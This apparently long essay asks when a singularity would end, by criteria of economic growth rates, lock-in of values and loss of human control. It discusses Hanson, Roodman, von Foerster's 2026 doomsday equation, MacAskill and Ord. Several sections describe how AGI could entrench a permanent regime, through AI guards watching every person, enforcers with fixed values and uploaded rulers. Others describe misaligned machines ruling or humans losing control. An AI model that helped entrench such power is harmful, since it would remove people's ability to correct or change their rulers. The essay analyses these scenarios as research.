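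| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings during the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 so far | about 60 times |
| The next mode, if there is one | a week to a month | unknown | 60 to 250 times, if the pattern holds |

The last row is hard to derive from the others. Shrinking a doubling time of 15 years by a factor of 60 would give three months, and shrinking it by a factor of 250 would give about three weeks. A range of a week to a month fits a starting point of about six years. Hanson's three-curve fit gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, on the theory that the economy is still speeding up towards that rate, and puts the next doubling time at 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If the pattern continued, the economy would double every few weeks or months, but the estimate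 can't be made much more precise.

Growth settles in this model because a new mode starts as a small sector that grows at its own fast rate inside a slow economy. Suppose a new sector makes up a millionth of the economy and doubles every month, while everything else grows by 0.4% a month. For a year hardly anyone would notice. In month 13 the sector is still less than 1% of the economy, and total growth is about 1.2% a month. By month 20 the sector is about as large as the rest of the economy, and total growth is about 50% a month. Total growth reaches 94% in month 24 and 99% in month 27. After that it can hardly rise, because the new sector is almost the whole economy. Nearly all of the increase happens in little more than a year, though no single month is obviously the end.

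Most inventions don't start a new mode, Hanson argues, because each industry is only a small part of the economy. Even a spectacular improvement in one doesn't change the overall growth rate for long. He thought radical nanotechnology, for example, would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of American output. Human labour is different, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would therefore be enough to start a new mode, even if they never became cleverer than people. Factories can make machines far faster than parents and schools can raise and train workers.

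### How long a steady rate could hold

Hanson points out in his Overcoming Bias blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that each past switch took less time than the old economy took to double. If the next one did too, the singularity would last less than 15 years. In Hanson's more detailed timetable for a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from the trend, and it might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

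The singularity would then be over by this criterion, even though the economy would be doubling every few weeks. People living at the time might not feel that anything had settled. In the farming era the economy doubled about once in thirty generations, so most people could expect to live much as their grandparents had. In the industrial era it doubles four or five times in a lifetime. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

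Such a rate couldn't last. If the new mode lasted for ten doublings of two weeks each, it would end within five months. Even a mode that doubled every two years would go through twenty doublings in forty years, and Hanson thought the economy would very likely meet fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. In five months, a person would barely have time to learn what had become normal, but minds that ran a thousand times faster than human ones would experience about four centuries.

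The steady rate could also give way to a faster mode. Suppose that each mode lasts ten doublings and is a hundred times faster than the one before. The industrial mode would last 150 years, the next one 18 months, and the one after that less than a week, with infinitely many later modes fitting into the same week. David Roodman (2020) noted in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that, under Hanson's approach, such a cascade would produce a finite-time singularity even though growth within every mode is merely exponential. Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect an endless series. But declaring the singularity over because growth has settled assumes that no further mode is coming. A steady growth rate is no evidence of that, since growth was also steady for thousands of years before industry.

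### When the earlier transitions ended

Hanson dates the end of the farming transition more consistently than its beginning. In IEEE Spectrum, he writes that it began about 10,000 years ago, when a few foragers settled down, and took a few millennia. *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, has growth speeding up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago and nearing full farming speed about 5,000 years ago. The transition may therefore have lasted about 5,000 years or about 95,000, depending on when it began. His fitted curves have farming overtake foraging in size between 4900 and 4700 BC, but that is the middle of the transition.

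The end of the Industrial Revolution ought to be easier to date, because there are records. Yet the candidates range over two centuries.

| Candidate date | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|
| 1820s | American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820 |
| 1830 | The historian T. S. Ashton ended his book on the Industrial Revolution there |
| 1840s | Britain had railways and heavy industry, which the historian Eric Hobsbawm took as a sign that it had industrialised |
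| 1900 | Hanson's blog has growth speeding up from 1600 until about then |
| 1903 | In Hanson's fit with four curves, the 15-year mode becomes the largest |
| About 1950 | Steady growth in world product begins, on the figures in IEEE Spectrum |
| After 2020 | In Hanson's fit with three curves, industry overtakes the old economy only in 2020 |

Some of this spread comes from measuring different things. Ashton and Hobsbawm were writing about Britain, while Hanson models the whole world, most of which industrialised later or hasn't finished. But Hobsbawm also thought it made no sense to ask when the revolution was complete, because its essence was that revolutionary change became normal from then on. He concluded that the revolution was still going on. Hanson uses almost the same criterion to decide that a revolution is over, since he counts it as finished once its pace has become normal.

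The two dates from Hanson's own fits are the most troubling, because the fits use the same data and have almost the same average error (1.8% and 1.7%) but put the midpoint of the transition 117 years apart. Hanson preferred the fit that gives 2020. On that fit, the economy should by now be well on its way to doubling every six years, which is growth of about 12% a year. But according to Roodman, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year. Unless AI changes this soon, 1903 looks like the better date.

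### What two transitions can show

Hanson's projection assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. There have been only two, or three if one counts the switch from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, to the growth of the human population. Two or three examples are unlikely to give a reliable range. The projected dates are even less reliable. Depending on the fit and on which earlier mode is used as the guide, the next transition falls in 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 or 2162, the first three of which have passed. When Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900, the three-curve model gave nearly the right doubling time for industry but put the transition forty years too late. He concluded that the models' estimates of timing were less reliable than their estimates of speed.

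Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million 750,000 years ago. These fit a steady doubling time of 220,000 to 250,000 years, but with so few data points, growth could have varied a great deal in between. The geneticists who produced the earliest figure said only that they could not reject exponential growth, and Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

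It is also unclear whether there were separate modes at all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the much faster growth of recent centuries could come from a new mode or from one continuous acceleration. Hanson found that a hyperbola had an average error of 10%, much worse than his own curves. But his curves ought to fit better, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

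Roodman, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed the continuous version. In his model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and random shocks push it up or down. The best fit to data since 10,000 BC implies that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. When he plots world product against the time left until 2050, with both scales logarithmic, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a straight line. If he is right, the economy has not had steady growth rates, so a singularity would not be a move from one steady rate to another.

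Roodman's model, extended into the future, makes an infinite economy almost certain, with 2047 as the median date. He doesn't believe this will happen, since it would break the laws of physics. He concludes only that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and might either surge or collapse. His hardest point for Hanson to answer is that economists can easily explain growth that speeds up, since a larger economy produces more ideas and everyone can use them, but have no equally simple explanation for steady growth. Standard models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes that something grows at a fixed rate. The steady growth of the industrial era could therefore be temporary.

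### The singularity due in November 2026

The date predicted for one finite-time singularity has passed. In *Doomsday* (1960), the Austrian-born physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

They started from the usual theory of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. But people can talk to one another and cooperate, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger human population might be better at dealing with nature and might grow faster because of its size. This gives the formula

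N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where N is the number of people, t is the year and t₀ is "doomsday". They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best values were t₀ = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, K = 179 billion and k = 0.99. The typical deviation was about 7%.

Since k is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday. The population doubles whenever half the remaining time has passed, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Von Foerster and his colleagues estimated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves to within about ten. They also ran it backwards to find "Adam", the time when there was just one person, and got 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

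The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. But the model was serious, and it stayed fairly accurate for decades. For mid-1960 it gives 2.8 billion people, when there were about 3 billion. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. By mid-2023 it was badly wrong, giving 54 billion people when the World Bank's figure is 8.06 billion. A month before the predicted date, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

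The growth rate had already peaked in 1963, at just over 2% a year, and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) puts the recent average at 0.85%. Under the formula, the rate would have kept rising, to about 15% by 2020.

The total stayed close to the curve for thirty years after the growth rate peaked because the population was at first growing faster than the formula predicted. In 1963 the formula predicted growth of only about 1.6%, and it didn't predict 2% until 1977. By then actual growth was slowing, but the population had built up a lead, and the curve didn't catch up until the early 1990s. Anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought that the acceleration was continuing long after it had ended. Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*,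 which helped make fears of runaway growth mainstream, came out in 1968, five years after the peak.

### Yakovenko's later fit

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, revisited the question in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the date of the singularity. This makes it easy to see when the data depart from hyperbolic growth.

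Yakovenko found that the hyperbola describes only the years from 1700 to 2000, whereas von Foerster had assumed it described all of history. Before that, growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BC and then sped up gradually. Around 1700 the number of people added each year rose about fourfold compared with the earlier trend, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This supports Hanson's view, since a single smooth acceleration wouldn't include such an abrupt change. From 1700 the line heads for zero in 2030, close to the date von Foerster gave in 1960, but after 2000 the data bend away from it.

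Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that follows it at first and then rounds off the infinity into a peak:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here C is 263 billion. The 32 hardly matters far from 2030, where the curve is almost a hyperbola. Near 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion and then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the 2080s.

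The forecast already looks too low, because the world's population in October 2026, 8.3 billion, exceeds the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's, but they would also have passed the maximum by the middle of 2026 if they had grown by even 0.8% a year since 2023. His curve allows growth of only about 0.4% in 2026. This makes the early peak doubtful, but it doesn't affect the finding that the population left the hyperbola.

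Yakovenko attributes the departure to a natural limit on the pace of growth. He measures the pace by the growth time, which is one divided by the current growth rate, so growth of 2% a year means a growth time of 50 years. On a hyperbola, the growth time equals the time left until the singularity, so it was about 300 years three centuries ago and should now be close to zero. Yakovenko argues that it can't become much shorter than a human life, much as the swirls within swirls in a turbulent fluid break down at very small scales. The shortest growth time on his curve is 64 years.

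That can't be a hard limit, because populations have already grown faster. When the world's growth rate peaked in 1963, its growth time was less than 50 years. By Roodman's figures, the population of the United States grew by 2.9% a year in the 1820s, a growth time of about 34 years. People could have gone on multiplying faster than they did, so something besides the length of a life must explain why they didn't.

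### How that acceleration ended

People started having fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had left no room for that choice. That is true of the equation, but the 1960 paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted to show how hopeless it was to extend a fixed model into the future, and to persuade people to act before nature did. He doesn't seem to have expected birth rates to fall so far without a worldwide mechanism. Some governments pushed or forced families to have fewer children, but births also fell in rich countries where families weren't forced.

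Our World in Data describes the result as a new balance, in which low fertility keeps population growth low, as high mortality once did. So unlike Hanson's economies, the population never settled at a faster rate of growth. Its growth rate rose, peaked and has been falling since, though the total is still rising.

So the acceleration ended because people changed their behaviour, not because they ran out of food or room, and it ended more than sixty years before the date on which the equation went to infinity. Growth also had a physical limit, since women can bear only so many children. Suppose the world population could have grown by as much as 4% a year, which is a very high rate for any country. The formula gives that rate in about 2002, so growth would have fallen below the curve after that even if parents had not changed their behaviour. One example can't show that accelerations usually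 end by choice, but it does show why a curve that fits the past can fail, as Modis's exponential curve also did. The formula left out the factor that would stop the growth, because that factor had hardly changed before.

### Wealth, people and ideas

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that the fall in fertility cancelled an economic singularity as well. For most of history, he argues, more wealth fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more wealth. This loop kept shortening the time the world economy took to double, which was on course to reach zero in the 21st century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. Wealth was still growing, but it no longer led people to have more children, so the number of people who might have ideas stopped growing ever faster. Machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing workers but couldn't invent anything.

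Alexander called his argument very speculative, and part of it depends on judging heavily processed graphs by eye. Another difficulty is that, in Roodman's figures, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same pace. If ideas depended only on the number of people, income growth should have slowed. Part of the explanation may be that a rising share of the population went into research, which can make up for slower population growth only until there is nobody left to recruit.

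If Alexander is right, AI could repair the broken link. Money could buy machines that do research, and their ideas would make more money to buy more machines. The machines wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people, provided their number could grow with the economy. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reaches a similar conclusion from standard growth models, which typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

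The steady growth since about 1960 would then be a pause in a much longer acceleration. Growth stopped accelerating because parents no longer had more children as they grew richer, not because it had reached a physical limit, so the acceleration could resume. If wealth could buy machines that did the work of researchers, the supply of researchers could grow with wealth again, even if parents' choices stayed the same. How long the renewed acceleration lasted would depend partly on whether the machines' owners kept spending the proceeds on more machines.

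## It ends when the course of the future is fixed

For people who care most about who holds power and what they do with it, the singularity is over once no later event is likely to change the broad direction of civilisation. That could happen while the economy was still growing and engineers were still inventing things. If growth had levelled off or become steady but rival governments were still fighting over what kind of world to build, the singularity would not yet be over in this sense.

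### The track hypothesis

Nick Bostrom suggested something like this in 1998, in a comment on Vinge's essay. He argued that a superintelligence would have its makers' values, unless they made a serious mistake, and would not change its most basic values later. It would also have the technology to make the world conform to them. Each set of values that influential people are likely to hold at the time therefore defines an attractor, a state of the world containing as much as possible of what those values favour. Bostrom thought the world might well settle into one of these attractors. He called this the track hypothesis, because events that started towards one attractor would continue until they reached it.

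If its makers valued only pleasure, for example, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom also gives a stranger example, a superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches. He saw nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

If the track hypothesis is right, the world would join its track when the first superintelligence acquired its values. The singularity would end then, because the outcome would no longer be in doubt. The world would reach the attractor much later, since just crossing the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light. For Vinge, the singularity starts when superhuman intelligence arrives, so it could begin and end on the same day, and nearly all the visible change would come afterwards.

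This depends on one set of values prevailing and then never changing. In his short comment, Bostrom mostly assumed this, and many years passed before anyone worked out in detail how it could happen.

### What counts as fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-term future as locking in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards. In a global value lock-in, the feature is the values of everyone powerful. Many values might have prevailed before the lock-in, but only a few could afterwards.

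Ord defined lock-in differently in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, as making key aspects of the future almost impossible to change. If an immortal dictator could change the constitution at any time, but it is practically certain that he never will, the constitution is locked in by the newer definition but arguably not by Ord's. The newer definition also allows the world to keep changing after a lock-in. For example, if many groups set off for the stars in different directions and nobody could ever coordinate them again, that would be a lock-in even if every colony kept changing.

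The definition is less helpful for setting a date, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty has to disappear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also admit that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the conviction of a thoughtful society that is open to persuasion but unlikely to change its mind.

### How machines could hold values still

Governments have failed to last for several reasons. Foreign armies invade them, which is how Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. Inventions change people's values. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Soldiers and officials join rebellions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could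 remove all these causes. They mainly argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

A regime that lasts needs a durable record of its goals, and written documents capture too little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. But an AI is software, so an institution could store a whole mind that had spent years learning exactly what the founders meant, and run it again whenever a hard case arose.

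The copies could stay exact for millions or billions of years. If each stored bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong result about three times in 10,000. With five copies it is wrong about once in 100,000, and each further pair of copies cuts the error rate about thirtyfold. This works only if the errors are independent, and a meteorite that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any that failed. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

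The institution also needs someone to act on the record. Human staff care about their own status and survival too, and their loyalties change, so the institution would instead give every essential job to AI systems that share its goals and don't age. That requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the problem is easier in this case than usual, because the systems needn't be much smarter than people or compete with unaligned machines, which a dominant institution could ban. They also think that if people build AGI widely without solving the problem, misaligned machines will probably end up ruling, which would leave little for human politics to decide.

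Finally, the institution has to withstand its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and say it could assign an AI guard to watch each person constantly. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, guarding 8.3 billion people would cost over $700 trillion a year, several times the world's income. But they cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and AGI could make the world much richer. They also doubt that total surveillance would be necessary, since it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

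They allow some exceptions. The institution could meet a more powerful alien civilisation, though probably not for billions of years. It would eventually run out of usable energy, and some physical event could disrupt the entire universe. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by giving up growth and new technology altogether.

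Lock-in also becomes more likely over time. If society has even a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, the chance that it has done so passes 50% after about 700 years and 99% after about 4,600.

### How temporary power could become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill adds other mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design their citizens could make them loyal, and so wouldn't need to spy on them. A religious zealot could alter his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith.

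The future might become fixed even without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too. How the universe is divided might then depend on who was richest or strongest when the launches began.

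None of this has to be in place from the start. Suppose a world government can make itself very likely to survive for ten years, and uses the time to secure another twenty, then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling, 17 of them cover more than a million years. A government with a 95% chance of getting through each period would have about a 42% chance of getting through all 17. If its chances improved along the way, as MacAskill expects, the overall chance would be higher.

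Escape velocity makes the end much harder to date, because the point of no return could come long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already shaped the far future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and machines then enforce a version of its liberal values. But the singularity still wouldn't have ended in 1787, because even if the founders made that outcome more likely, nobody could have been confident of it then or since.

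MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are. This could mean that events are certain to settle part of the question of how good the future will be, or that they have a one-in-three chance of settling all of it. Either way, he expects most of the question to be open in 2100, so the singularity would probably not be over by this criterion.

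MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, compared society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) counts the idea that society is malleable at first and rigid later among the book's contentious claims, and there has been a lot of change in history so far. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his summary argues more simply that values and institutions change largely because technology, the economy and the population do, so once those slow down, values should too.

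Others are less convinced. Holden Karnofsky, of the blog Cold Takes, had argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it hand-wavy. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later helped to write the fuller argument. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* accepts that events this century could have very persistent effects, but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. For example, immortal rulers might learn from their mistakes and become wiser than mortal ones. This is a serious objection to MacAskill's advice on improving the future, but it matters less for dating the end of a singularity, because the course of the future could be fixed even if nobody could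 tell whether it was a good one.

### Safety without a fixed course

Ord wants a different kind of stability, which he calls existential security. In *The Precipice*, an existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in *What is existential security*). To reach it, people have to get out of immediate danger and then build safeguards against later dangers. Only after that would they begin what Ord calls the long reflection, in which they take their time to work out what kind of future they want before acting on the answer. Proposed lengths for this reflection range from centuries to millions of years, according to *Long reflection*.

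Safety has to last because small risks add up. If the risk of catastrophe in each century is r, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. With a risk of just 0.1% per century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries.

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nil |
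| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, then a tenth lower each century | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Ten thousand centuries is a million years, which Ord calls fairly typical for a mammal species. The last row of the table is his own example. The risk starts at 1% and falls to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is better than 90%, however long humanity lasts, because the risks add up to only 10%. A constant risk would add up without limit, making catastrophe certain eventually. But the risk doesn't have to fall forever if the future is finite. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

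So one safe century can't establish existential security, and neither can a single successful treaty. What matters is the total risk that remains.

### Two dates and two verdicts

Suppose governments get AI and the worst weapons under reliable control in 2080, and people then argue for 5,000 years before agreeing on what to do with the galaxy. The danger ends in 2080, but the course of the future stays open until 7080, so someone who defines the end by lock-in would have to say that the singularity lasts until then.

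If a dictator took over in 2080 with machines that could keep his regime in place for as long as the stars last, the singularity would end that year by the lock-in criterion. By Ord's criterion it would never end well, because humanity would never reach existential security. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice*, Ord describes humanity's potential as all the futures that people could still bring about, and he counts a locked-in dystopia among the catastrophes that destroy it. On this view the dictator's takeover is itself an existential catastrophe, so existential security is impossible afterwards.

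Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't think lock-in is always bad, since people might want to make basic rights or a ban on some terrible weapon permanent. MacAskill adds that anyone with firm values has a reason to lock them in, because leaving the future open risks letting fascists take over later. Fascists would reason the same way, and the dictator in the example would presumably approve of the world of 2080.

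Ord's kind of stability also requires some lock-in. A society can't reflect safely for centuries unless something reliably stops its members from seizing power or building doomsday weapons. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill called this the lock-in paradox, because some institutions have to be permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that only a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection, could change. It would lock in humanity's survival but leave its values open to change.

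Hanson thinks this is dangerous. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of the book, argues that a central power strong enough to hold back competition while everyone reflects would also be strong enough to impose its own values, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. The danger is real, and it grows with the length of the reflection. Reflecting faster would reduce it. Machine minds that ran a thousand times faster than human ones could get through 5,000 years of argument in five, which would bring the two dates close together, but people would have to trust the machines to do the arguing for them.

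### Whether the danger would pass

Existential security requires existential risk to fall a long way and stay low. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) is mainly about how much it is worth spending to reduce existential risk, but much of its argument bears on whether the danger would ever end. Many people who think the present risk is high also believe in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by a long safe one. The dangerous period would have to be short for humanity to have a good chance of surviving it. If the risk is 20% per century, that chance is 64% if the period lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten, and about 1% if it lasts twenty.

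People who think the present is dangerous usually argue that powerful new technologies make it so. Thorstad points out that future technologies will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning might imply that the risk will rise. Something would have to reduce the risk, and he finds the usual explanations of what would do so too weak.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would represent at most twenty times as many people as their governments do. If its concern about existential risk grew in proportion, it would increase at most twentyfold, but he thinks lasting safety needs an increase orders of magnitude larger.

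Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but notes that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though every country would prefer the others to pay.

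Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. The distances between stars might give better protection, but only after many millennia.

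Shulman is more optimistic. According to *Time of perils*, he thinks the rate of catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from every natural disaster. Ord argues that one good institution can lower the risk in many later centuries, and that the number of new dangers may be limited because technology may reach a ceiling. His second point answers part of Thorstad's objection, since technologies can't keep getting more dangerous once people have stopped inventing them. But people would still have to control the dangerous ones they already had.

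In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage the risks. This is roughly the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, so his paper doesn't refute their argument. But if he is right about everything else, lasting safety may depend on the kind of power that could lock in its own values, and people might have to choose between making the future safe and keeping it open.

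### Whether fixed values would stay fixed

A mind that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change what it wants. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because it catches only mistakes in copying. Hanson observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, he notes, but it "consistently rots". Death may also matter less than MacAskill supposes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Sandberg's analysis, which found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

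Their main reply to drift is to keep going back to the original interpreter. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote to each person, and people later learn to copy themselves a thousand times before an election. The institution could start several fresh copies of its first interpreter, explain the new situation to each in a different order, and have them discuss it. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. If the copies couldn't agree, the institution could ban the copying of people, or stop anyone from hearing the arguments that caused the disagreement. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

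A regime could probably prevent its values from drifting if it were willing to stop learning, but would find this harder if it wanted to go on learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that institutions that took philosophy seriously might end up with much the same values, wherever they began. Bostrom's separate tracks would then merge into one, and it would matter less who built the first superintelligence.

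Competition might also break a lock-in. Hanson thinks MacAskill's case depends on one power with stable values taking over the world, which he finds hard to imagine unless a single AI gets far ahead of everyone else. In a comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his essay on LessWrong, one reader argued that being able to redesign minds works like faster evolution, so some will lock themselves in but lose to those who can still change.

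That argument is strongest when a regime fixes its methods as well as its goals, because a government that fixed only its goals could still adopt every new weapon. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI systems might be equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals, in which case no set of values would have much advantage. This seems too optimistic for some values, since a state that spends half its income on its citizens' leisure has less left for defence than one that spends nothing on it. Competition might still fix the future, as Hanson says, by making the fittest values the most common, without anyone having chosen them.

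Another reader of MacAskill's summary thought that colonies in different star systems would develop different values because signals between them take years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that each expedition could carry an exact copy of the same values, along with rules for settling any differences if the colonies met again.

Fast growth could make all of this harder. Suppose the leading power's economy is ten times the size of its rival's, but the rival's doubling time is a tenth shorter. The rival would need about 450 years to catch up if the leader's economy doubled every 15 years, but only about two and a half years if it doubled every 30 days. New weapons and ideologies would also arrive faster, so a regime might have to survive as many in a year as earlier governments faced in a century.

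MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion from fast growth. If growth keeps accelerating, a small lead could quickly become decisive, and the leader could stop its rival from growing at all. The turmoil would also give rulers a strong reason to entrench themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people might need unusually stable institutions just to live out their natural lives safely. Fast growth therefore makes stability both more desirable and harder to achieve. If no one wins while growth is fast, the future may not become fixed until growth slows.

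### Evidence beyond a quiet interval

A long peace is weak evidence that the future is safe or settled. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk of catastrophe is below 0.1% per century, people would need about 3,000 centuries without one. Even that would be less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction.

Better evidence that the future was fixed would be that the causes of earlier upheavals had gone. A regime's survival would no longer look like luck if no rival could build an army in secret, several changes of leadership had left the main policies intact, and engineers had good reason to think that few important inventions remained. Outsiders could also start up an old copy of the AI that interpreted the regime's constitution and compare its answers with the current version's. If the answers differed, the regime's values had drifted,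 even if there was no unrest.

The best evidence of existential security would be safeguards that had worked under strain. Inspectors might have caught a real attempt to build a forbidden weapon, for example, or a treaty might have survived the collapse of a government that signed it. Estimates of the remaining risk would also have to keep falling as people learned more about new dangers.

These tests don't show whether the future is still open. A society in the middle of a long reflection and a well-run tyranny could both go centuries without a war or a rebellion, and citizens designed to be loyal would tell an interviewer they were content. The difference would appear only when many people wanted something that those in charge did not, and either got it or failed to.

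## It ends when humans can no longer steer

A dictator who fixed the future with obedient machines would still be a human making decisions. Vinge predicted a more drastic change in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that "the human era will be ended" shortly after superhuman intelligence appeared. He argued that a machine like the one Good imagined would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

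There is a good case for calling this loss of control the end of the singularity, although Vinge put it at the start. People want to know when the singularity will be over largely because they want to know how long they have to prepare, bargain, vote and protest. Once human decisions can no longer affect the outcome, there is no point in doing these things. The machines may go on inventing, or fight one another for the galaxy, but for human purposes the singularity is over. Historians similarly say that the Aztec Empire ended in 1521, when its capital fell to the Spanish and their allies, although a great deal happened in Mexico afterwards.

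By this criterion, the singularity can end while growth is still speeding up. It can also end without lock-in, since rival machines might leave the future undecided for a million years without giving people any say in it. And it can end without anyone dying, since people might be healthy and rich but have no influence.

### A test for control

We can test human control by asking, for each decision, who could stop, reverse or redirect it, and what they would have to give up to do so. People have little control over a decision if changing it would mean giving up more than they could bear to lose.

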